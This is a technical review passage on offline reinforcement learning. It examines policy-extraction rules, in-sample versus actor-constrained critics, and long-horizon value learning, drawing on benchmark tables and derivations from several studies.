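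In many of the tasks, online training reduced only the error on states the policy reached, and the other two errors often stayed completely flat. The error on states the policy reached was also the best predictor of its return. Park and colleagues infer that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can on states like those in the log, and that performance depends mostly on generalisation to new states.

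The first half of that inference is less well supported. A flat error means that further training didn't bring the policy closer to the expert on logged states, which could also happen if the policy were stuck. These agents used AWR, whose limits the same study documents. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that distance from an expert is a poor measure where several actions are equally good.

Another experiment in the paper supports the second half without a critic. It compared imitation policies trained in the ant maze on two encodings of the same states. One encoding used the robot's plain coordinates, and the other passed each coordinate through 32 smooth step functions, which preserves the same information. The two encodings gave nearly identical errors on the training and held-out states, but the second led to much better actions on the states the robot reached and much better performance.

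If generalisation is the problem, a dataset that covers more states should help even if its actions are worse. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while collecting data for an ant maze and for a robot hand that turns a pen. Performance generally improved with wider coverage. When the maze dataset was small, DDPG+BC benefited from the better critic that wider coverage allows, while AWR made poor use of it.

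They also tried improving the action at the moment the agent takes it. After the actor proposes $a$, their method OPEX applies one step of

$$a \leftarrow a + \kappa\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

with the frozen critic. This takes one extra line of code and no retraining. A second method keeps training the actor on states that it meets during testing, still with the critic frozen. On many of eight tasks, both beat standard IQL and reranking, often by a wide margin. In the OPEX comparison, the critic and the trained actor are the same as in IQL, so the gain shows that the critic held useful information which AWR had not passed on.

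### Asking the critic about unlogged actions

These results complicate the original argument for in-sample learning. The critic learns without evaluating any action outside the dataset, but the actor objective that makes the best use of that critic evaluates such actions at every training step.

During value learning, an inflated value spreads to earlier states. The critic is fixed during policy extraction, so if it overrates an action, the actor may learn to take that action, but the error doesn't spread to other values. DDPG+BC also usually needs the critic only near logged actions, where its slope has some basis in data. In-sample targets therefore still keep the values of unseen actions out of value learning, but they can't prevent the final policy from exploiting an error in the critic.

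How far the actor can safely move from the actions in the dataset depends on how varied those actions are. Park and colleagues searched values of $\alpha$, which controls how strongly the actor is held to the data, from 0 (no constraint) to 1 on the ExORL tasks and from 10 to 300 on the Kitchen tasks. Part of this difference reflects the scale of the rewards, but it also makes sense that an actor needs less constraint when the dataset already contains a wide range of actions.

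On expert data, by contrast, AWR can be safer. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who divided a total improvement strength $T$ into $K$ steps of size $T/K$ and trained one actor per step. With an IQL critic, they started from either AWR or a version of DDPG+BC that averages the critic over the actor's random actions. With a single step ($K=1$) at $T=1.5$ on the expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, the AWR actor kept a high return, while the DDPG+BC actor failed.

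In the longer chains, even when the first actor uses AWR, every later actor maximises the critic's value at its own sampled actions while staying close to the previous actor. Training therefore evaluates the critic at unlogged actions from the second actor onward. The longer chains collapsed on these two datasets, as one would expect if the critic were unreliable just outside a narrow band of expert actions.

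The comparison is limited because the same $T$ doesn't move both kinds of actor equally far. For the gradient-based actor, $T=1.5$ corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.67, which means weaker imitation than in any setting Park and colleagues tried on Hopper, so stronger imitation might have prevented the failure. Choi and colleagues also used only four seeds, and their AWR chains don't cover every task and setting.

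Elsewhere, longer chains helped at moderate strengths, but with gradient-based actors the gain disappeared at every length at the largest $T$.

There is a mathematical reason why several steps can differ from one larger step. Suppose an action has two coordinates, its value is $-\frac{1}{2}(x^2+2y^2)$, and the starting point is $(1,1)$. If each step maximises the value minus a penalty on squared distance, one step of size $h$ ends at

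$$\left(\frac{1}{1+h},\ \frac{1}{1+2h}\right).$$

Two steps of size 1 end at $(1/4, 1/9)$. A single step needs $h=3$ to reach $1/4$ in the first coordinate, and it ends at $(1/4, 1/7)$, so repeated steps can reach actions that no single step can. Whether those actions are better depends on the critic. In a separate test with TD3+BC, Choi and colleagues compared actors kept close to their immediate predecessor with actors all kept close to the first one. The difference averaged −0.73 points but ranged from +24.9 on Hopper's medium data to −32.8 on HalfCheetah's expert data.

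### Replies to "always use DDPG+BC"

Park and colleagues advise practitioners always to use DDPG+BC instead of weighted imitation, whatever the critic, though other work has found exceptions. Park and colleagues followed this advice in *Flow Q-Learning*, whose one-step policy also learns from the critic's gradient.

Methods that learn only a state value have no $Q$ to differentiate with respect to the action, so the actor has no gradient to follow. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses such a method and estimates an action's advantage from the change $V(s')-V(s)$. The paper uses AWR, and also gives the original reason for it, which is that AWR stays within the hull of logged actions and avoids evaluating others. The paper notes that the advantage estimate credits the action for lucky transitions, so it is biased when the environment is random.

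*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) studied robots that alternate between collecting a batch of their own experience and learning from it. Actors trained to maximise the critic did not improve on any task, and reranking-style methods clearly outperformed them. According to the paper, this happened because the critic's signal becomes harmful as new, diverse data shift the distribution of actions. Park and colleagues' main comparison used fixed logs, so both findings can be right.

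The advice also doesn't carry over directly to discrete actions, because an action such as "press button 3" has no gradient.

Kang and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice a year earlier. They recommended IQL and critic regularized regression as default methods, and suggested that AWR-style improvement generalises best across datasets. But they compared complete algorithms, so the critics also differed. On six control tasks from RL Unplugged, a collection of logs from agents in training, IQL totalled 3,077 and the one-step method 2,038. Both train the actor by advantage-weighted imitation, so the actor objective can't explain the difference. Their preference for AWR may partly reflect stability. TD3+BC totalled 737.8 on locomotion at its best during training, but only 597.7 when they averaged its final evaluations.

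### How much the implementation matters

Kang and colleagues also changed IQL's implementation one choice at a time on D4RL locomotion. Five changes each lowered the total score by about 100 points or more:

| Change to IQL | Drop in total score |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate for the actor | 14.4% |
| Same action variance in every state | 14.6% |
| Higher $\tau$ | 16.2% |
| Actor trained after the critic instead of alongside it | 16.3% |
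| No reward normalisation | 17.2% |

For comparison, IQL, CQL and the one-step method were within 14 points of each other in the 2021 locomotion results. A difference between two papers' results can therefore easily come from settings that neither paper discusses. These figures are based on three seeds, and the entry for action variance is doubtful because the paper's summary describes its effect on IQL as negligible.

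The result for training order is odd because the actor has no influence on IQL's critic, so the drop must come from the actor's side. An actor trained alongside the critic learns from changing advantages, which might keep it from fitting the errors of one final critic too closely, but Kang and colleagues did not test this. A fair comparison of extraction rules therefore requires the same training schedule and other actor settings, as well as a frozen critic.

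### Better extraction on longer tasks

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, IQL agents failed to master four long robot tasks and failed completely at one of them, rearranging eight cubes. The agents already used DDPG+BC, which Park and colleagues chose over AWR because of the 2024 results, and the test goals needed little generalisation beyond the data. Reducing both of the 2024 bottlenecks was therefore not enough for IQL to master these tasks.

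They traced part of the problem to value learning with a puzzle that has no policy extraction step, because the agent just takes the action with the higher value. The agent moves through a line of states, each with two actions. The correct one moves it forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data cover both actions in every state, so the critic never has to estimate the value of an unseen action.

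One experiment compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 rewards before it bootstraps. As the task grew from a line of 256 states to one of 4,096, ordinary Q-learning's performance fell faster. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but ordinary Q-learning's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Small errors in each target had accumulated over many rounds of bootstrapping, and in-sample targets don't prevent this accumulation.

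The best extraction rule also changed on these tasks. SHARSA's high-level policy chooses a target state instead of a torque, and a small change to a state may be meaningless because a button in the puzzle tasks is either on or off. Park and colleagues therefore used reranking at that level instead of following the critic's gradient.

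## Must the critic be in-sample if the actor is already held to the data?

In-sample targets keep the values of unseen actions out of training. An actor that stays close to the logged data gives some of the same protection, because a critic that bootstraps from the actor's actions mostly evaluates actions like the recorded ones. IQL's restriction to logged actions might then be unnecessary, or even harm performance. Experiments can test this by keeping the rule for choosing actions fixed and changing the critic, the reverse of the previous section's experiments.

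### Three critics behind one imitation policy

Lin and colleagues ran something close to this test on 30 goal-reaching tasks from OGBench. They trained a flow policy to imitate the log, froze it, and had a separately trained critic pick the best of $N$ actions that the policy proposed. The critics were IQL, plain Q-learning, and a transitive critic, which builds the value of a long route from the values of two shorter ones. As a baseline they used a version of IQL whose actor learns from the critic. These are the success rates in per cent, with five tasks per environment and five seeds:

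| Environment | Imitation alone | IQL, trained actor | IQL, reranking | Q-learning, reranking | Transitive, reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 25 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 49 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 7 | 19 | 50 | 33 | 61 |
| Ant playing football | 15 | 78 | 93 | 89 | 74 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 | 61 | 26 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 31 | 64 | 71 | 58 | 78 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 1 | 28 | 84 | 87 | 54 |
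| Average | 14.2 | 47.9 | 68.5 | 61.5 | 57.0 |

With the same frozen policy, the IQL critic scored about 7 points higher on average than the Q-learning critic. It led in four environments, by 4 to 18 points, and trailed in two, by 3 and 7. This is some evidence for in-sample value learning. But replacing IQL's trained actor with reranking, while keeping its critic, changed the score by about 21 points.

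The 7-point difference is spread unevenly across tasks, as the humanoid maze shows. On two of its five tasks, the Q-learning critic scored 76% and 88%, close to IQL's 81% and 93%. On the other three, it never reached the goal, while IQL scored 57%, 19% and 0%.

Lin and colleagues report that Q-learning improved on IQL by 212.8% in the puzzle, but their comparison used reranking only with the Q-learning critic. Reranking with IQL's own critic closes 56 points of the 59-point gap.

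#### What the comparison leaves unspecified

Lin and colleagues do not say which next actions enter the Q-learning critic's targets. With continuous actions, the maximum in those targets needs a source of candidate actions. They contrast their method with earlier ones that use the imitation policy during critic learning, which suggests that theirs does not, but they name no alternative. If the targets search over freely chosen actions, the result means that a critic can still rank familiar actions well despite many bad queries. If they use the logged next action, the critic is really a SARSA critic, and both sides of the comparison are in-sample.

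They also don't specify how the baseline's actor learns from IQL's critic. Their settings include a coefficient for this step, ranging from 0.4 to 2.5, but don't define it. A weak extraction rule or poor tuning could explain part of the 21-point gain.

The number of candidates, $N$, is another weakness. For the IQL and transitive critics, Lin and colleagues tuned $N$ separately for each task, choosing from six values between 1 and 32 by the average success of the same five seeds. They list no values for Q-learning. On three of the five ant-maze tasks, the best setting for IQL was $N=1$, which makes the critic irrelevant and leaves only imitation. On one of those tasks IQL scored 11%, while the imitation policy alone scored 24%. If the listed settings are right, two runs of what should be the same policy differed by 13 points, so a 7-point average lead should be read with some caution.

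Another baseline, contrastive RL with a jointly trained actor, complicates the case for reranking. It reached 88% in the ant maze and 69% in the humanoid maze, higher than anything in the table, but it almost never solved the puzzle and averaged 42.5% overall.

#### Whether the actor has to be frozen

Lin and colleagues argue that training the actor and critic together creates a harmful loop, in which the actor moves towards overrated actions and the critic's errors then grow. IQL doesn't use the actor to compute the critic's targets, so this loop can't explain why IQL gains from reranking.

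Their ablation suggests that the improvement comes from choosing among several actions. On the puzzle, the jointly trained IQL actor succeeded 32.0% of the time when it proposed a single action. Its success peaked at 71.6%, when it proposed four actions and the critic chose one. The frozen imitation policy peaked at 78.2%, with 16 candidates. The difference between these peaks is within the spread across seeds, so the evidence that freezing the actor helps is much weaker than the evidence that reranking helps.

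### Too many candidates

On the two-cube task, success depended strongly on $N$:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL critic | 5.3 | 69.3 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| Transitive critic | 5.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 11.7 | 11.2 |

Picking at random among 32 candidates gave 6.7%, so the critic's ranking produced the gain. Going from one candidate to two can help this much because the agent chooses at every step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the imitation policy proposes a ruinous action 3% of the time, and the critic always ranks that action below a safe one. With one proposal per step, the agent completes about 5% of its runs. With two, it fails only if both proposals at some step are ruinous, so it completes about 91%.

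The later decline comes from the same search. If 1% of proposals fall where the critic is badly wrong, about 2% of pairs and more than a quarter of sets of 32 will contain such an action. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an extreme-value effect, in which the maximum over a larger set is more likely to be an action with a falsely high value and little support in the data. An in-sample critic does not prevent this, because the search happens after training.

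They address this by changing the score to the average of several critics, minus a multiple of the critics' disagreement, plus a bonus for actions that are likely under a separate imitation model. They standardise the bonus within each state's set of candidates, so that a given weight has roughly the same effect in every state. With this score, they settled on 1,024 candidates after performance levelled off. The useful number of candidates therefore depends on how the agent guards against the critic's errors when it acts, and the best $N$ for one method may not suit another.

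### When the critic holds the actor to the data

The critic can also keep the actor near the data. CQL does not constrain the actor directly, but it lowers the values of actions that the actor favors and that are missing from the dataset. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty on the two-cube task. The actor stayed closest to the imitation policy's usual actions at a strength of 2, but success was highest at 10 and fell when they raised the penalty further.

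Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* that a close relative of CQL arrives at exactly the one-step policy, even though CQL and one-step learning look like opposites. CQL's critic evaluates unlogged actions and changes along with the actor, while the one-step critic learns $Q^\beta$ from logged actions and does not depend on the actor.

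#### The equivalence

The proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, positive rewards, exactly computed targets, and an actor that uses only in-support actions. It also replaces the squared error with a cross-entropy loss, which treats $Q/(Q+1)$ as a probability. The critic bootstraps from the current policy $\pi$, so its target is

$$y(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a').$$

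The penalty, with a coefficient of exactly 1, is the average of $\log(Q+1)$ over the policy's actions minus its average over the logged actions. For a single state and action, part of the penalty cancels part of the loss, which leaves

$$-\beta(a|s)\,y\,\log\frac{Q}{Q+1} + \pi(a|s)\,\log(Q+1).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{\beta(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\;y(s,a).$$

Each update therefore shrinks the value of any action that the policy takes more often than the log does. Now define $\tilde Q = Q\,\pi/\beta$. Averaging $Q$ over the policy's actions is the same as averaging $\tilde Q$ over the *behaviour's* actions, because the factor $\beta/\pi$ cancels the policy's own probabilities. The update becomes

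$$\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\beta}\,\tilde Q(s',a'),$$

which is the SARSA equation, so $\tilde Q = Q^\beta$. The critic sampled every next action from the new policy and still ended up storing the values of the old one. If the actor maximises the logarithm of the critic, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\log Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\log Q^\beta(s,a) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\beta(\cdot|s)\big).$$

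This is one step of improvement on $Q^\beta$ with a penalty for leaving the data. The best policy is proportional to $\beta(a|s)\,Q^\beta(s,a)$.

In the state with left (worth 1, nine logged actions in ten) and right (worth 2, one in ten), that policy goes right 18% of the time. This is only a small improvement over the log's 10%, since a coefficient of 1 is heavy regularisation. The critic's final values are odder, because left gets $1\times0.9/0.818$ and right gets $2\times0.1/0.182$, which both equal 1.1. At the equilibrium, the critic gives the good action and the bad one the same value, and only the policy contains the information about which is better.

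Eysenbach and colleagues extend the result to weaker penalties by mixing $\pi$ with $\beta$ in the targets, the critic's penalty and the actor's penalty, all in the same proportion. They state, without the proof, that this version also holds for squared error. CQL's own penalty does not fit the argument, however. With a squared error it *subtracts* an amount that depends on $\pi/\beta$,

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

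and subtraction does not cancel the policy's probabilities in the next target. Real CQL therefore keeps doing several steps of improvement under a penalty, and only experiments can tell how close it comes to one-step learning.

#### How far it carries over

In small deterministic gridworlds that met the assumptions, the two methods gave almost identical action probabilities, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.999. Regularisation helped in one of these gridworlds, where the data contained only one route to the goal. Without it, the learner overestimated the value of actions it had no data on and took them.

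To test ordinary CQL, Eysenbach and colleagues built a gridworld in which one-step learning moves away from the best reward in a few cells. CQL with a penalty coefficient of 10 made the same mistakes. They then randomly rearranged the rewards 100 times and compared the two methods in states where CQL chose a suboptimal action. In most of these gridworlds, the methods agreed far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Agreement was strongest at moderate penalties. A very large penalty pushed CQL towards the random logged behaviour, and a small one pushed it towards Q-learning.

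They also compared the two methods on four D4RL datasets. The one-step critic underestimated the actual returns on all four, as expected, because it learns the value of the behaviour policy and the new policy is better. CQL, whose main theoretical attraction is a lower bound, overestimated the returns on two. CQL's actions moved closer to the logged ones during training, although its actor's objective has no term that rewards this. Their squared error relative to the logged actions was still about three times that of an actor with an explicit penalty.

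The equivalence fails on harder tasks. In the 2021 results, CQL scored more than twice as high as the one-step method on AntMaze, which could not happen if the two always learned the same policy. Classifying a critic by whether it evaluates unlogged actions can still mislead, because a critic that does so may learn values close to those of the logged behaviour if the penalty is strong enough.

### Critics that bootstrap from a constrained actor

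ReBRAC gives the clearest view of how an actor's restraint protects a critic that isn't in-sample. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built it from TD3+BC. The actor maximises $Q(s,\pi(s)) - b_1(\pi(s)-a)^2$, and the critic's target is

$$r + \gamma\Big( Q_{\hat\theta}\big(s',\pi(s')\big) - b_2\big(\pi(s')-a'\big)^2 \Big).$$

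The critic evaluates the actor's own next action, and the second term charges for its distance from the logged next action $a'$. They also used deeper networks, layer normalisation in the critic, larger batches on locomotion, and a discount factor of 0.999 on AntMaze. Then they removed these parts one at a time:

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Dexterous hand | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
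| Full ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No penalty on the actor | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No penalty in the target | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| No layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |

The penalty on the actor mattered far more than the one in the target, which had almost no effect, because without the actor's penalty the targets contain whatever actions the critic overrates most. Holding the actor to the data can therefore replace in-sample targets, but on AntMaze it was not enough. Even with the actor's penalty, the score there fell to 0 without layer normalisation. Tarasov and colleagues cite related work in which layer normalisation kept the critic's values from extrapolating catastrophically, and it likely helps here for the same reason. A constrained actor still proposes actions slightly off the data, so the critic's values have to be reasonable there.

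With both methods tuned on four seeds and tested on ten new ones, ReBRAC had higher average scores than IQL in all three domains: 81.2 to 72.9 on locomotion, 76.8 to 58.3 on AntMaze, and 58.6 to 53.4 on the dexterous hand. This reverses the AntMaze lead that IQL held over TD3+BC in 2021. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic. With the usual discount factor, ReBRAC's AntMaze score dropped to 21.0, well below IQL's, and Tarasov and colleagues leave testing their design changes on IQL to future work.

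IQL has an advantage on some tasks that the best scores don't show: it does better when a researcher gets only one try, as happens when policies can't be tested in the real environment. Tarasov and colleagues estimated the score a researcher would get by trying a few settings at random and keeping the best. With one try, IQL led ReBRAC on locomotion (65.0 against 62.0) and on the hand tasks (53.1 against 44.1), but ReBRAC was far ahead on AntMaze (67.9 against 29.8). With three tries, ReBRAC led on all three sets of tasks.

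#### Flow Q-learning

FQL holds its actor to the data in a different way. Park, Li and Levine give its one-step actor the same random noise $z$ as the flow policy $\mu$ that imitates the log. The actor minimises

$$-Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\lVert a - \mu(s,z)\rVert^2.$$

If half the logged trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, some noise values give a left turn and others a right turn. Each noise value pulls the actor towards the turn it gives, so the actor can keep both routes.

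FQL's lead over IQL on OGBench says little about their critics, since the actors also differ. Park, Li and Levine also ran methods that share FQL's code and flow policies:

| Method | Critic's next action | How it improves the policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQL | From the actor | Critic's gradient, one-step actor | 44% |
| IFQL | None (IQL critic) | Reranking of a flow policy | 30% |
| FBRAC | From the actor | Critic's gradient through every flow step | 29% |
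| FAWAC | From the actor | Advantage-weighted imitation | 16% |

FBRAC differs from FQL only in how the gradient reaches the policy, yet it scored 15 points lower. IFQL, which uses an in-sample critic, did as well as FBRAC and about as well as ReBRAC (31%). The best method here therefore uses a constrained-actor critic, but such a critic gives no advantage by itself.

The better method also varied by environment. FQL scored much higher in the large ant maze (79% against 28% for IFQL), ant football (60% against 33%) and the scene with a drawer and a window (56% against 30%). IFQL scored higher in the large humanoid maze (11% against 4% for FQL) and the 4×4 puzzle (25% against 17%).

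Comparing SRPO with Consistency-AC comes a little closer to changing only the critic. Both distil a generative imitation policy into a faster actor, as FQL does, but SRPO takes its critic from IQL, while Consistency-AC bootstraps from its actor. SRPO averaged 14% and Consistency-AC averaged 25%. This favours the constrained-actor critic, although the two methods also use different generative models and train their actors differently.

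*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new critic, which models the whole distribution of returns, with both an FQL-style actor and reranking. The critic was competitive in both cases. The paper describes such critics as sometimes beneficial and explicitly doesn't claim that they always beat existing methods.

### Good policies with poor critics

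All these comparisons judge critics by the policies they lead to. In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022) evaluated the critics directly. They trained agents on nine locomotion datasets with four methods: TD3+BC, CQL, IQL and COMBO, which extends CQL with data from a learned simulator. They then sampled actions from these agents, added noise, and used each critic to rank the actions in every state. The reference ranking came from a nearly optimal agent trained online.

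IQL's critic identified the best action more often than CQL's or COMBO's on all nine datasets. On Hopper's medium data, it did so 14.9% of the time, compared with 4.7% for COMBO's critic, yet COMBO's policy scored higher, at 92.2 to IQL's 64.6. Many of the best agents had critics whose rankings barely correlated with the reference.

The absolute correlations should be interpreted with caution. No critic's rank correlation was above 0.16 on any dataset, so the test compares poor rankings with slightly better ones. The reference critic also evaluated actions unlike those its own policy would take.

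Even so, the result makes sense for pessimistic methods. In the equilibrium that Eysenbach and colleagues describe, the critic gives equal values to every action the policy still takes, and the policy's action probabilities reflect the ranking instead. CQL and COMBO only approximate that equilibrium, but a similar flattening would make their critics rank actions poorly even when their policies are good, so those critics would be a bad choice for reranking. IQL's critic isn't pushed toward equal values in this way, because the policy never affects it. This may be why it works well when another policy proposes the actions.

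Fu, Wu and Boulet kept IQL's critic and replaced AWR with an actor that follows the critic's gradient and also imitates the logged actions. The total score rose from 690 to 759, with a gain on every dataset. Their measurements of the policies also suggest why accuracy alone is a poor guide. On Hopper's medium data, COMBO chose the best of five agents' actions in 34% of states and the worst in 31%. This risky behavior helped on Hopper but lowered the score on the two-legged walker, where a bad action can end the run early.

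### Long tasks

On tasks that take thousands of steps, the choice between in-sample and constrained-actor critics matters much less than the number of updates a value has to pass through. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) compared both kinds of critic on five of the hardest OGBench tasks, with 100 million to a billion transitions per task. SAC+BC, like ReBRAC, bootstraps from an actor that imitates the logged actions. TD is ordinary temporal-difference learning, and DCRL is the paper's own method.

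| Task | IQL | SAC+BC | TD | $n$-step TD | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 5 | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 20 | 19 | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 17 | 11 | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 41 | 39 | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 16 | 15 | 11 | 49 | 55 | 64 |

IQL and SAC+BC score within 6 points of each other on every task. Using $n$-step targets raised TD's average from 11 to 49. Park and colleagues had already found that $n$-step targets help, in a more tightly controlled comparison in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They gave SAC+BC $n$-step targets, left the networks and objectives otherwise identical, and got much better results on many tasks, even with the most data. Shortening the *policy's* horizon through subgoals also helped, but on a different set of tasks.

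DCRL shortens the chain of updates further. In a deterministic goal-reaching task, the value of a route can be $\gamma$ to the power of its length, so a route's value is the product of the values of its two halves. At $\gamma=0.99$, a 200-step route is worth 0.134, which is the square of the 0.366 that each 100-step half is worth. DCRL repeatedly halves a recorded stretch down to single steps, then trains the values from the shortest pieces up. If the values of 64-step pieces are already known, DCRL needs 5 rounds of bootstrapping to cover a 2,048-step stretch, whereas an $n$-step target with $n=64$ needs 31.

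Those products give only the values of recorded routes. A second loss uses $n$-step targets and an upper expectile to find shortcuts across different runs. Both losses evaluate the critic only at logged actions, so DCRL is in-sample in that respect. It succeeds on these tasks, so IQL's failure on them does not come from staying in-sample. Like ENQ, though, DCRL applies the expectile to whole outcomes, and Jeon and Lee limit the method to deterministic environments.

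When Jeon and Lee trained the long stretches before the short ones, success in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. In a line-of-states puzzle like the one Park and colleagues used, DCRL's value error stayed fairly flat as the task grew from 256 to 2,048 steps, while the error of $n$-step learning rose quickly.

The cube tasks don't fit this explanation. IQL beat $n$-step TD and DCRL on four cubes, and SHARSA far outperformed all three. Jeon and Lee point out that these tasks have shorter horizons than the giant maze, so something other than horizon length makes them hard.

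Shorter horizons also have a drawback in principle. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from fixed-length segments can make optimal and suboptimal policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data. Suppose two actions both lead to ten steps without reward, and only one leads to a reward on the eleventh. A learner that scores ten-step segments by their own rewards cannot tell which action is better. Bootstrapping at the end of the segment can recover the difference, provided the critic's estimate there is accurate.
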